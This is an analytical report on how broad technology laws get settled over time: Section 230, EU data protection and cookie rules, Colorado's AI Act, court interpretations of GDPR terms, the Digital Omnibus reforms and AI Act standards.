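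Courts have changed Section 230 more than Congress has. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that judges have steadily reduced the law's usefulness over three or four years. Its latest example is *California v. Meta*, in which the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that a company denied Section 230 protection cannot appeal immediately. The court treated the law as a defence against liability, not a right to avoid the lawsuit. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, predicts longer and more expensive cases for small services as well as large ones. Both authors defend a strong Section 230, so they have reason to stress the damage.

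Whether *Zeran* locked in a mistake depends on what one thinks Congress wanted. Critics, including Justice Thomas, say the Fourth Circuit read "publisher" too broadly, while the law's two original sponsors have defended broad protection. The recent rulings suggest the reading may not be permanent, but they have worked around *Zeran* and left its treatment of distributors in place.

### Two European directives

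The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 put most of its duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. This definition suited a bank or hospital that keeps files on people, but it was less clear whether it covered a search engine, which indexes pages that other people wrote. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man had asked Google to remove links to 1998 newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property to cover debts. The advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended finding that Google was not the controller of personal data on other people's pages. He warned that, read literally, the Directive seemed to cover even somebody reading a newspaper on a tablet. The Court nevertheless held that Google was a controller and had to remove such links in some cases.

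The ruling came 19 years after the Directive and applied its broad wording to a technology its drafters did not foresee. Supporters of the ruling see this as how the law should work. The ruling also required a private company to weigh a person's privacy against the public's interest in finding information, an arrangement few people would have designed from scratch.

The GDPR, which the Commission proposed in 2012, replaced the Directive in full. Unlike the Directive, which each country had to write into its own law, the GDPR applies directly. Legislators raised the maximum fines and dropped the general duty to notify a regulator before processing data, but kept the Directive's basic structure, including its reliance on controllers, and most of its broad terms.

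The EU's rule on cookies, the small files that websites store on visitors' devices, comes from the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. At first, sites had to inform users and let them refuse. In 2009, legislators replaced this with a duty to obtain consent, and the Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. Throughout these changes, the rule continued to cover storing or reading information on a user's device, except where strictly necessary for the service.

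This trigger fits the harm poorly. A site may need consent to count its visitors with a harmless cookie, while a company that tracks people through their account logins may avoid the cookie rule, though not the GDPR. In January 2017 the Commission proposed a replacement, the ePrivacy Regulation. Mondaq's *ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive potentially shelved* explains that it would have let users approve chosen websites in advance, and that the EU had meant to pass it together with the GDPR. Reuters' *EU ditches plans to regulate tech patents, AI liability, online privacy* (Foo, 2025) reports that national governments could not agree on the cookie rules or on how services might detect child abuse material.

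The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposed ePrivacy Regulation, and its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made this official in October. The Commission said there was "no foreseeable agreement" and that newer laws and technology had made the proposal "outdated", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Long awaited ePrivacy Regulation is finally dead* (2025). The older ePrivacy Directive therefore stayed in force. The law firm Reed Smith complains in *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg* that authorities now stretch the directive's wording "beyond its borders". In November 2025 the Commission tried again with a narrower proposal, which would move much of the cookie rule into the GDPR and allow more exceptions.

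### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's legislature passed the first broad AI law of any US state in 2024. The law aimed to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and insurance. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but at a special session in August 2025 legislators delayed it to June 2026 to leave time for revisions, StateScoop reports.

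Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, claiming among other things that key provisions were unconstitutionally vague, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ joins xAI in lawsuit challenging Colorado AI Act*. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in April 2026. Colorado's attorney general, whose job was to defend the law, agreed with both to seek a pause. The court's order stopped him from enforcing the Act while legislators considered replacing it, according to the National Law Review.

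According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced a new bill on 1 May, the House passed it by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The new Act covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. Deployers must tell people that they use it, explain its role after an adverse decision, and let people correct wrong data and request human review. Developers must document how the technology works and its limits.

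PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is only partly right that the state refined its law by focusing on outcomes instead of the technology. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) lists what legislators removed, including compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. These provisions required companies to look for harm before it happened, so removing them weakened the law. The 2024 Act already centred on consequential decisions, so the law's wording changed more than its framework. However, its main aim moved from preventing discrimination to helping people understand and challenge a decision.

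The new trigger also leaves some cases in doubt. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a system "materially influences" a decision if its output affects the result and is more than a trivial factor. The attorney general published draft rules in August and a revised version on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the revised draft still goes beyond the statute on this point. The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but Crenshaw replies that this statement does not bind the attorney general later.

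As of early December 2026, neither version has imposed a duty on anybody. The new Act's duties start on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules by then. The lawsuit is unfinished, since the court gave xAI 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before suing.

### The six laws compared

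The table counts years from the adoption of the disputed wording to the decision that settled the main dispute about it.

| Law | Term or rule | Years to settlement | Who settled it | Did the frame change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) | "Exceeds authorized access" | 35, in part | US Supreme Court | No |
| Electronic Communications Privacy Act (1986) | 180-day rule for stored messages | 24 | One federal appeals court, on constitutional grounds | No |
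| Section 230 (1996) | "Publisher or speaker" | Under 2 | One federal appeals court, which others followed | No, apart from an exception in 2018 |
| EU Data Protection Directive (1995) | "Controller", for search engines | 19 | EU Court of Justice | No, and the GDPR kept it |
| EU cookie rule (2002, amended 2009) | "Consent" | 10 | EU Court of Justice | No, and the 2017 replacement failed |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | "High-risk" AI system | 2, by replacement | State legislature | In part, before the law applied |

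Courts settled the first five disputes, but each had to wait for a suitable case. The length of the wait had little to do with how hard the question was. Zeran sued within a few months of Section 230 becoming law, but the Supreme Court let lower courts disagree for years about "exceeds authorized access" before it took Van Buren's case.

Only Colorado's legislators replaced part of the frame, and they did so before companies had to comply, as path dependence would predict. But many people still think that hacking law should punish break-ins and that data protection law should bind whoever controls the data, so those frames may have lasted on merit. The 180-day rule and the cookie trigger are better evidence of lock-in, because the Justice Department and the Commission each proposed or supported a change that legislators then failed to pass. In both cases, disagreement among legislators or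 agencies did more to block the change than the cost to companies of refitting their systems.

### What six cases can show

All six laws are well known because people fought over them. A law that works without much dispute produces few lawsuits, and so few articles. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, for example, a contract is not invalid merely because someone signed it electronically. The act's broad definition of a signature covers typed names and clicked buttons, and the law rarely makes the news.

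If scholars write mostly about laws that fit their problem badly, readers can greatly overestimate how common such laws are. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 technology laws fit badly, and that scholars write about 80% of those but only 5% of the other 80. They would cover 16 laws that fit badly and four that don't, so a reader of their work would conclude that 80% of technology laws fit badly, when the true share is 20%.

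The six cases therefore can't show how often vague laws become locked in, or that vague laws do worse than precise ones, since the only bright-line rule among them is also one of the worst failures. The waiting times are biased in the other direction, because the table can't include a figure for a term that no court has settled. The cases do show that a frame can outlast official support for changing it, and that a court can take decades to answer a basic question about a criminal law.

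The AI laws could also be clarified sooner than the older ones, because Korea's government can write binding definitions by decree and the European Commission can adjust parts of the AI Act. No agency had general power to write such definitions for the first five laws. California's experience suggests that this power does not guarantee speed. In 2020 its voters told a new privacy agency to write rules on automated decisions, in a provision that Zweifel-Keegan calls "essentially a placeholder". The resulting rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

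## How have the GDPR's broad terms changed since 2018?

Legislators have not reworded the GDPR's central terms since the law began to apply in May 2018, but the meaning of those terms has changed. Most of the change has come from rulings of the Court of Justice, and some from guidance that national regulators agree on together in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The most important rulings concern "personal data", which determines whether the law applies at all; "legitimate interests", which can allow an organisation to use data without consent; and Article 22, which limits decisions made by a computer alone.

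### Personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The word "identifiable" is vague because the definition does not specify who must be able to identify the person. On an absolute reading, data are personal for everyone if anyone can link them to a person. On a relative reading, the same file can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. Supporters of either reading can cite the law's preamble, which refers to means that the organisation "or another person" is reasonably likely to use to identify someone.

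Patrick Breyer, a German politician and privacy campaigner, brought the first major test case, over federal government websites that kept their visitors' internet (IP) addresses. Breyer's address could change with each connection, so the government could not identify him from the address alone, though his internet provider could. In *Breyer* (2016), about eight years after he first went to court, the Court of Justice held that the address was personal data for the government if it had legal means, reasonably likely to be used, of getting the missing information. German law seemed to provide such means, because after a cyberattack a website operator could ask the authorities to obtain the information from the provider. The address would not have been personal data for the government if the law had forbidden identification, or if identification had taken disproportionate time, money and labour.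 The Court was interpreting the 1995 Directive, but the GDPR defines personal data in much the same way.

After *Breyer*, lawyers still disagreed about pseudonymised data, which has had names removed and can be linked back to people only with separate information, such as a key. The leading case followed the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. The EU's General Court annulled his decision in 2023, partly because he had not checked whether Deloitte could identify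 anybody.

The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 4 September 2025. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sets out three findings. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because the pseudonyms may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. The SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The judgment concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR has identical definitions. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as a victory for the relative view.

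Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to a laboratory. The records are personal data for the hospital, which must tell patients about the laboratory. They may not be personal data for the laboratory, in which case the GDPR would not bind it. That depends on what else the laboratory holds or could buy and how good its software is, so the answer may change as software improves. It is also unclear how far the hospital must foresee what the laboratory will do with the records. Regulators published draft guidance on such pseudonymised data in January 2025 and were still finalising it more than a year later, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

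### Legitimate interests

An organisation that relies on legitimate interests must pass the purpose, necessity and balancing tests, and the GDPR's wording leaves all three open to interpretation. The first major ruling came from a competition case. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining its users' data with data from other websites and apps without their consent. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, challenged the order, and a court in Düsseldorf asked the Court of Justice whether the company could rely on legitimate interests instead of consent.

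In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that Meta could not rely on "legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data, to personalise advertising. Even though the social network is free, its users cannot reasonably expect it to profile them for advertisers without their consent, so their interests outweigh Meta's. The ruling did not exclude every kind of marketing, since the GDPR's preamble gives direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest. G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, notes that the ruling raised doubts about using the same ground to develop AI.

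The next dispute was about whether a purely commercial interest can be legitimate. In 2018 the Dutch tennis association, the KNLTB, sold its members' contact details to two sponsors, a sports retailer and a gambling company. The Dutch regulator fined it €525,000, reasoning that only an interest recognised in law can be legitimate. In *KNLTB* (October 2024), the Court disagreed and held that any lawful interest may qualify, including a commercial one. But the Court made the necessity test difficult to pass. It noted that the association could have asked its members first, and doubted that tennis players would expect a gambling company to get their details. It left the final decision to the Amsterdam court.

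Four days later the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on legitimate interests, its first on the subject since the GDPR began to apply. Like the Court, it interprets purpose broadly and necessity strictly. The purpose test is now fairly clear and easy to pass. The necessity test is also clearer, because a firm that could have asked people will struggle to pass it. The balancing test now has a list of relevant factors, such as how sensitive the data are and what people expect, but nobody has set how much each one counts, so two careful firms could still reach opposite conclusions about the same processing.

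### Automated decisions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, with exceptions for contracts, national law and explicit consent. People subject to such decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The wording leaves open when a decision is solely automated and how much a firm must explain.

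In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. An applicant whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores and kept the rest as a trade secret. It argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its logic, and the lender could not have explained it because it didn't know it. It is now unclear how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the ruling to apply, for example when a clerk reads it alongside three payslips.

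*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) dealt with what explanation a person is owed after an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The customer won a ruling that the credit agency owed her an explanation but could not get it enforced, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to provide. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an agency could explain how different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the claim against the person's right to an explanation. The ruling suits a credit score with a few dozen inputs, but it is less clear what would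 be an adequate explanation for a decision by a large neural network, whose developers may not know which inputs mattered.

| Ruling | What it settled | Time since May 2018 | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* | No legitimate interest in personalised ads on a social network without consent | 5 years 1 month | Other uses, including AI |
| *SCHUFA* | A credit score can itself be a decision | 5 years 6 months | What "draws strongly" means |
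| *KNLTB* | A commercial interest can be legitimate | 6 years 4 months | How to weigh the interests |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | People can demand an intelligible explanation | 6 years 9 months | Opaque models and trade secrets |
| *EDPS v SRB* | Pseudonymised data may not be personal for everybody | 7 years 3 months | How hard a recipient could try, and onward transfers |

The average wait for these rulings is a little over six years, or longer if counted from 1995, when the Directive already contained versions of all three terms. That is much faster than the 35 years American courts took to interpret "exceeds authorized access", but slow for firms that had to comply from the first day. Each ruling refined the law by replacing a broad uncertainty with a narrower one, but none changed what the law regulates.

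### Why national regulators diverged

Each member state has its own regulator to enforce the GDPR, and Germany has one in every federal state. When processing crosses borders, the regulator in the country of the firm's main EU office leads the case. For many of the largest American technology firms, that country is Ireland. The lead regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead regulator rejects a reasoned objection, the case goes to the EDPB, which normally decides by a two-thirds majority, and the lead regulator must follow that decision.

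Max Schrems's privacy group noyb filed complaints against Google, Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR began to apply. France's regulator handled the Google complaint because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet control the relevant processing, and it fined Google €50 million less than eight months later. Ireland's regulator led the Facebook and Instagram cases. Its draft decision on Facebook, in October 2021, accepted that a firm could base personalised advertising on its contract with users. Other regulators objected, and the EDPB overruled Ireland. Ireland announced fines totalling €390 million in January 2023, four years and seven months after the complaints. Meta then switched to legitimate interests as its legal basis, lost that argument in the *Bundeskartellamt* case, and began to ask for consent in November 2023.

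The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two regulators, because the French one could act alone while the Irish one needed other regulators' agreement. Workload also matters. Regulators across the EU receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, according to the Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR. But the Facebook case shows that the dispute procedure can produce a single answer, though it does so late and only for the firm in the case.

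EU legislators have since passed a regulation on procedure. The Council, where the member states' governments vote, approved it on 17 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council formalises streamlining of GDPR rules for data transfers between countries* (2025). heise online's *GDPR* describes it as a "mini-reform" aimed mainly at the "Ireland problem". An investigation should take no more than 15 months, or 27 in complex cases, whereas Ireland had needed 40 months to produce its draft on Facebook. Complaints will also have to meet the same admissibility conditions everywhere. The new rules apply from April 2027. They do not change which authority leads a case or define any of the GDPR's terms. Faster decisions may therefore reach the Court sooner, but they won't necessarily agree with each other before then.

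### The GDPR and generative AI

Generative AI is a good test of the GDPR because legislators adopted the law in 2016, before such products were on the market. Developers collect text and images from millions of web pages, many of which contain personal data, and need a lawful basis under Article 6 to do so. G'sell, a law professor, considers consent virtually impossible at that scale. A developer cannot ask every person a web page mentions, and consent must be for a specific purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have. Developers are therefore left with legitimate interests as a lawful basis.

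In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB for a common position, and the board answered that December with Opinion 28/2024. It accepted that developers may rely on legitimate interests if they pass the usual three tests. Building a chatbot to help users can be a legitimate aim, but the developer must show that less personal data would not be enough. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the earlier breach may make its later use unlawful, so a firm that adopts somebody else's model should check how the developer trained it. If the model is anonymous, even then the GDPR applies to its later operation only if that involves new personal data.

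The opinion soon affected Meta's plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta had suspended them in June 2024 after the Irish regulator objected, and it revived them once the opinion was out. A German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused in May 2025. On a preliminary examination, it found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, given the safeguards it had offered, including a right for users to object. This was an urgent ruling by one national court and binds nobody outside the case, but the judges applied wording from 2016 to a new technology without much difficulty.

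The accuracy principle is harder to apply to chatbots. Article 5 requires firms to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. A complainant told the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept getting his date of birth wrong. OpenAI replied that it could only block all personal data about him, which would restrict public access to information about a public figure. In Norway, another man complained that ChatGPT had falsely claimed he had murdered two of his children. G'sell concludes that compliance appears unattainable because nobody can prevent all false outputs or reliably correct them afterwards. That would follow if the law required every answer to be correct, but it requires reasonable steps, judged by the purpose of the processing. An EDPB report of May 2024 similarly accepted that training may not aim at factual accuracy, but held that OpenAI must warn users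 about false outputs and that the accuracy principle still applies. Nobody has yet established which steps are reasonable.

The right to erasure raises the question of whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that it does not, because the numbers inside a model do not correspond to information about identifiable people. The EDPB disagreed five months later, saying that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, on purpose or by accident, is negligible, and that regulators must judge this case by case. If a model does contain personal data, honouring one person's request could mean retraining the whole model without that person's data. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", a way to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model, but G'sell doubts that it would satisfy the law. Filtering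 a name out of the model's answers is easier, and regulators may come to accept this as enough.

Regulators have also disagreed about how severely to act, and Italy's was the strictest. It restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the measure a month later, after OpenAI added information for users, an age check and a way to object to training. It fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 while it considered the company's appeal. The regulator also blocked the companion chatbot Replika, whose developer it later fined €5 million, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Ireland's regulator preferred negotiation. It went to court in August 2024 over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, but dropped the case when X agreed to stop using the disputed data.

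The lead-authority system explains part of this. When Italy acted on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI had no main office in the EU, so there was no lead authority and each country could act alone. Once OpenAI set one up in Ireland, the Irish regulator became the lead authority for new processing. The early disagreement over ChatGPT was therefore partly about jurisdiction, and it might have occurred even under a much more precise law.

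G'sell argues more generally that broad, principle-based statutes can become obsolete within a few years when technology changes quickly. She finds the GDPR "ill-suited" to advanced AI and thinks regulators' guidance, though well informed, gives firms little certainty. She would prefer more concrete and adaptable standards. But the regulators maintain in *Digital Omnibus* (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), which summarises a joint opinion, that legitimate interests can already cover AI development in some cases, so the GDPR needs no special provision for it.

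Both are partly right. G'sell's evidence shows great uncertainty but not obsolescence, and regulators and the Cologne court have found ways to apply the general standards. The most serious misfit is in Article 9, a more rigid provision that bans processing sensitive data, such as health data or political opinions, unless one of ten listed exceptions applies. Legitimate interests is not one of them. A developer that scrapes the web will collect some sensitive data however hard it tries not to. The regulators saw no need for a new rule on the vague term "legitimate interests", but they welcome a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in AI systems by accident.

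### The Commission's proposed changes

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed substantive reform of the GDPR, in the same package of digital laws as the AI Act amendments. G'sell had written that September that such reform looked unlikely.

The most disputed change was to the definition of personal data. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the Commission wanted to add three sentences:

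1. Information is not personal data for everyone merely because someone else can identify the person.
2. It is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use.
3. It does not become personal data for that organisation merely because a possible later recipient could identify the person.

The Commission said this change would write the Court's case law into the text. HSF Kramer's *Digital omnibus a victory for technology or commerciality* says the change is arguably a clarification, and IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus* says its second sentence only repeats the preamble. The regulators replied that the changes "clearly go beyond" the case law and would significantly narrow the concept.

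The proposed third sentence is the best support for the regulators' objection. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel*, the Court held that information can indirectly become personal data for an organisation that makes it available to somebody able to identify the person. If the laboratory in the earlier example passes its coded records to an insurer that can match them to its customers, the laboratory may be handling personal data under that ruling, and so have duties to the patients. Under the proposed sentence, the insurer's ability to identify the patients would not by itself give the laboratory those duties. *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2025), written for the digital rights network EDRi, warns that companies could escape the law by claiming that they have no means or intention of identifying anyone.

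This amendment would therefore change the frame, since it would reduce what the GDPR regulates. The other proposals would mostly change duties or exceptions.

| Proposal | Kind of change | What national governments did |
|---|---|---|
| New definition of personal data | Partly case law, partly a narrower frame | Dropped it and drafted a separate article on pseudonymisation |
| Power for the Commission to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal | Changes who decides the frame | Removed it in their first compromise |
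| Article 88c, confirming legitimate interests for AI | Writes regulators' guidance into the text | Rejected it in April 2026, then brought it back in revised form |
| Exception for sensitive data left in AI systems | New exception to a closed list | Kept a version with more safeguards |
| New wording for automated decisions | Loosens a limit on firms | Removed the main change in their first compromise |
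| Definition of "scientific research" | Defines a vague term | Removed it in their first compromise |
| Higher threshold and longer deadline for reporting data breaches | Detail | Not a main point of dispute |

Article 88c is based on an opinion of the EDPB, so it would give guidance binding force before the Court had tested it. ICLE, an American think tank that favours the reform, supports this because, it argues, the guidance leaves regulators the widest possible discretion and developers without real certainty. The Commission's version included safeguards and an unconditional right to object. However, it would only confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interests, and they would still have to pass the balancing test. Most of the uncertainty is in that test, so the article would settle less than either side suggests.

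The change to Article 22 would partly undo the Court's ruling in *SCHUFA*, which treated the article as a ban on solely automated decisions with a few exceptions. The Commission's text instead listed when such decisions are allowed, and let a firm treat one as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The regulators asked for clearer wording. They also supported a common definition of scientific research, which Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, expects would influence EU copyright and research law too. If it does, the definition will be harder to correct later because several laws will depend on it.

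### Objections and progress

Wyber mentions a warning from more than 130 civil society organisations and unions that the package is the EU's largest rollback of digital rights. The regulators regret that the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026). They also oppose treating people's requests to see their own data as abusive because the requests serve a purpose other than data protection. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, gives the example of Uber drivers who used such requests to defend their employment rights.

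Supporters of reform have the opposite complaint. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the proposal's greatest weakness was its silence on enforcement, because the same authorities that had read the GDPR so broadly would read the new exemptions narrowly. The Dutch regulator's strict reading of "legitimate", which lasted until the Court rejected it, supports this argument. But regulators have also been more permissive than their critics feared. Hamburg's view of AI models would leave much of the technology outside the GDPR, though other regulators rejected that view.

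Stieffatre's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* reported that, from the start, Slovenia, Estonia and Austria saw no need to amend the GDPR, while Germany was in favour. By March 2026 the first compromise had dropped the new definition, the Commission's power over pseudonymised data and the central changes on research and automated decisions, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* attributed these cuts to the law's standing as the cornerstone of EU data protection.

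Some of the substance then returned in other provisions. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, contained a new Article 29a on pseudonymisation, which would move parts of the preamble into the binding text. It also covered what happens when an organisation passes pseudonymised data to someone who can identify the person, a question the Commission's third sentence had tried to settle. A September version went further. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, reports that it would have treated pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual, while leaving the general definition alone. For such an organisation, this would have much the same effect as changing the definition.

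The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. It keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, on which the EDPB would give technical and legal advice. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the position would also let firms train AI on personal data under the legitimate interests basis in Article 6, with a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. Germany had wanted the GDPR amended but was unhappy with the proposed cookie rules, among other things, and had asked for an impact assessment first. The Council rejected the Commission's plan for a single browser setting for cookies that websites would have to respect. It would keep the ePrivacy Directive's consent rule and add exceptions to it.

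As of early December 2026, none of these amendments is law. The European Parliament has not agreed its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, and members have tabled more than 1,800 amendments to the package. *EU lawmakers' digital simplification amendments show divide over privacy* (Tar, 2026) finds members split over the definition of personal data and over cookies. In March, the governments' leaders asked for an agreement by the end of 2026. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the Court's interpretations of the definition and the three terms still apply.

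The Commission proposed the AI Act amendments on the same day as its GDPR changes, and they were in force eight months later. This is roughly what the theory of increasing returns predicts. Most of the AI Act's duties had not yet begun, so changing them disrupted few existing arrangements, whereas the GDPR has eight years of rulings, compliance systems and institutions behind it. The AI negotiations also moved faster because the high-risk duties were due to start soon, while the GDPR talks had no such deadline. Most governments kept the GDPR's definition, at least in name, and the regulators advised them to do so because they thought it protected people better than the alternative, so the GDPR's resistance to change does not prove lock-in.

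## How are the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems being made specific?

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems are worded generally, as many of the GDPR's are, but EU legislators planned for technical standards to supply the detail before anyone had to comply. Article 15, for example, requires providers to design high-risk systems with an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". A robust system keeps working despite errors, faults or unexpected inputs. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 sets no minimum and prescribes no way to measure it.

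The choice of accuracy measure matters. Suppose a company uses AI to sort 1,000 job applicants, of whom 100 are suitable. A tool that rejects everybody is useless, but it is 90% accurate because it is right about the 900 unsuitable applicants. A second tool that finds 80 of the suitable applicants and wrongly passes 150 of the others is only 83% accurate, but employers would prefer it. Neither percentage shows whether the mistakes fall mostly on women or on older applicants. A technical standard could specify which measures providers should report and how to test for them. It would be harder for a standard to settle whether 83% is enough, because that depends on what happens to the people the tool gets wrong.

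### Where the chain stalled

Article 15 has to pass through several hands before it becomes specific.

| Step | Who acts | Position of Article 15 in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament and Council | In force since August 2024; the Omnibus on AI left its wording alone |
| Standardisation request | Commission | Sent in May 2023, revised in June 2025 |
| Technical standard | European standards bodies | Still in development |
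| Reference in the EU's Official Journal | Commission, after its own review | None |
| Assessment before sale | Provider, sometimes with an outside body | Not yet compulsory |
| Enforcement | Mostly national authorities | From December 2027 at the earliest |

The fourth step gives a standard its legal effect. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, a provider can still comply, but it has to work out what "appropriate" means and persuade the authorities that it is right. If it is wrong, it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

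The lack of standards has a more direct effect on providers of some biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance. These providers may assess their own systems if they apply harmonised standards in full, but they must use an outside assessor if no such standards exist.

The standards meant to make the Act's high-risk rules specific have been delayed. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's three recognised standards bodies, to write them by April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026, reports that the two bodies missed this deadline and a later one of August 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. It began work while the Act's text could still change, because the Commission made its request more than a year before legislators adopted the Act.

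In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. One measure lets a draft go straight to publication after a favourable vote at the consultation stage.

CEN and CENELEC have completed one standard, EN 18286, which their national members approved in June 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets out how a provider of AI systems should run a quality management system. The Commission published the standard's reference in October, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists it as taking legal effect on 14 October. The Estonian standards body EVS says the standard helps especially with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A provider that follows EN 18286 will have procedures for checking accuracy, but the standard does not specify how accurate its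 system must be.

The other standards were at different stages in July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026):

- Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation, as was one on terminology.
- A draft on computer vision had finished its consultation, and the drafters were working through the comments.
- Drafts on bias and on data quality were with the Commission, and the committee expected to consult on them in September.

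Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the list contained no general draft on the first two. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its consultation to its reference in the Official Journal. If the drafts on bias and data quality take as long, their references will appear around September 2027, less than three months before the first high-risk duties begin. Drafts that enter consultation later will probably not be ready by then.

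Under the Act, if the standards bodies are late, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself, which carry the same presumption of compliance as the standards. But these were not ready either when legislators amended the Act in July 2026. The way the standards bodies work has also drawn criticism. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to let the public see more of the process, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

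### Guidance from the Commission

The Commission's guidelines are a faster source of detail. The Commission published the first two sets in February 2025, including guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February, two days after the prohibitions began to apply. By comparison, the EU's data protection regulators took more than six years to draft joint guidelines on "legitimate interests" under the GDPR.

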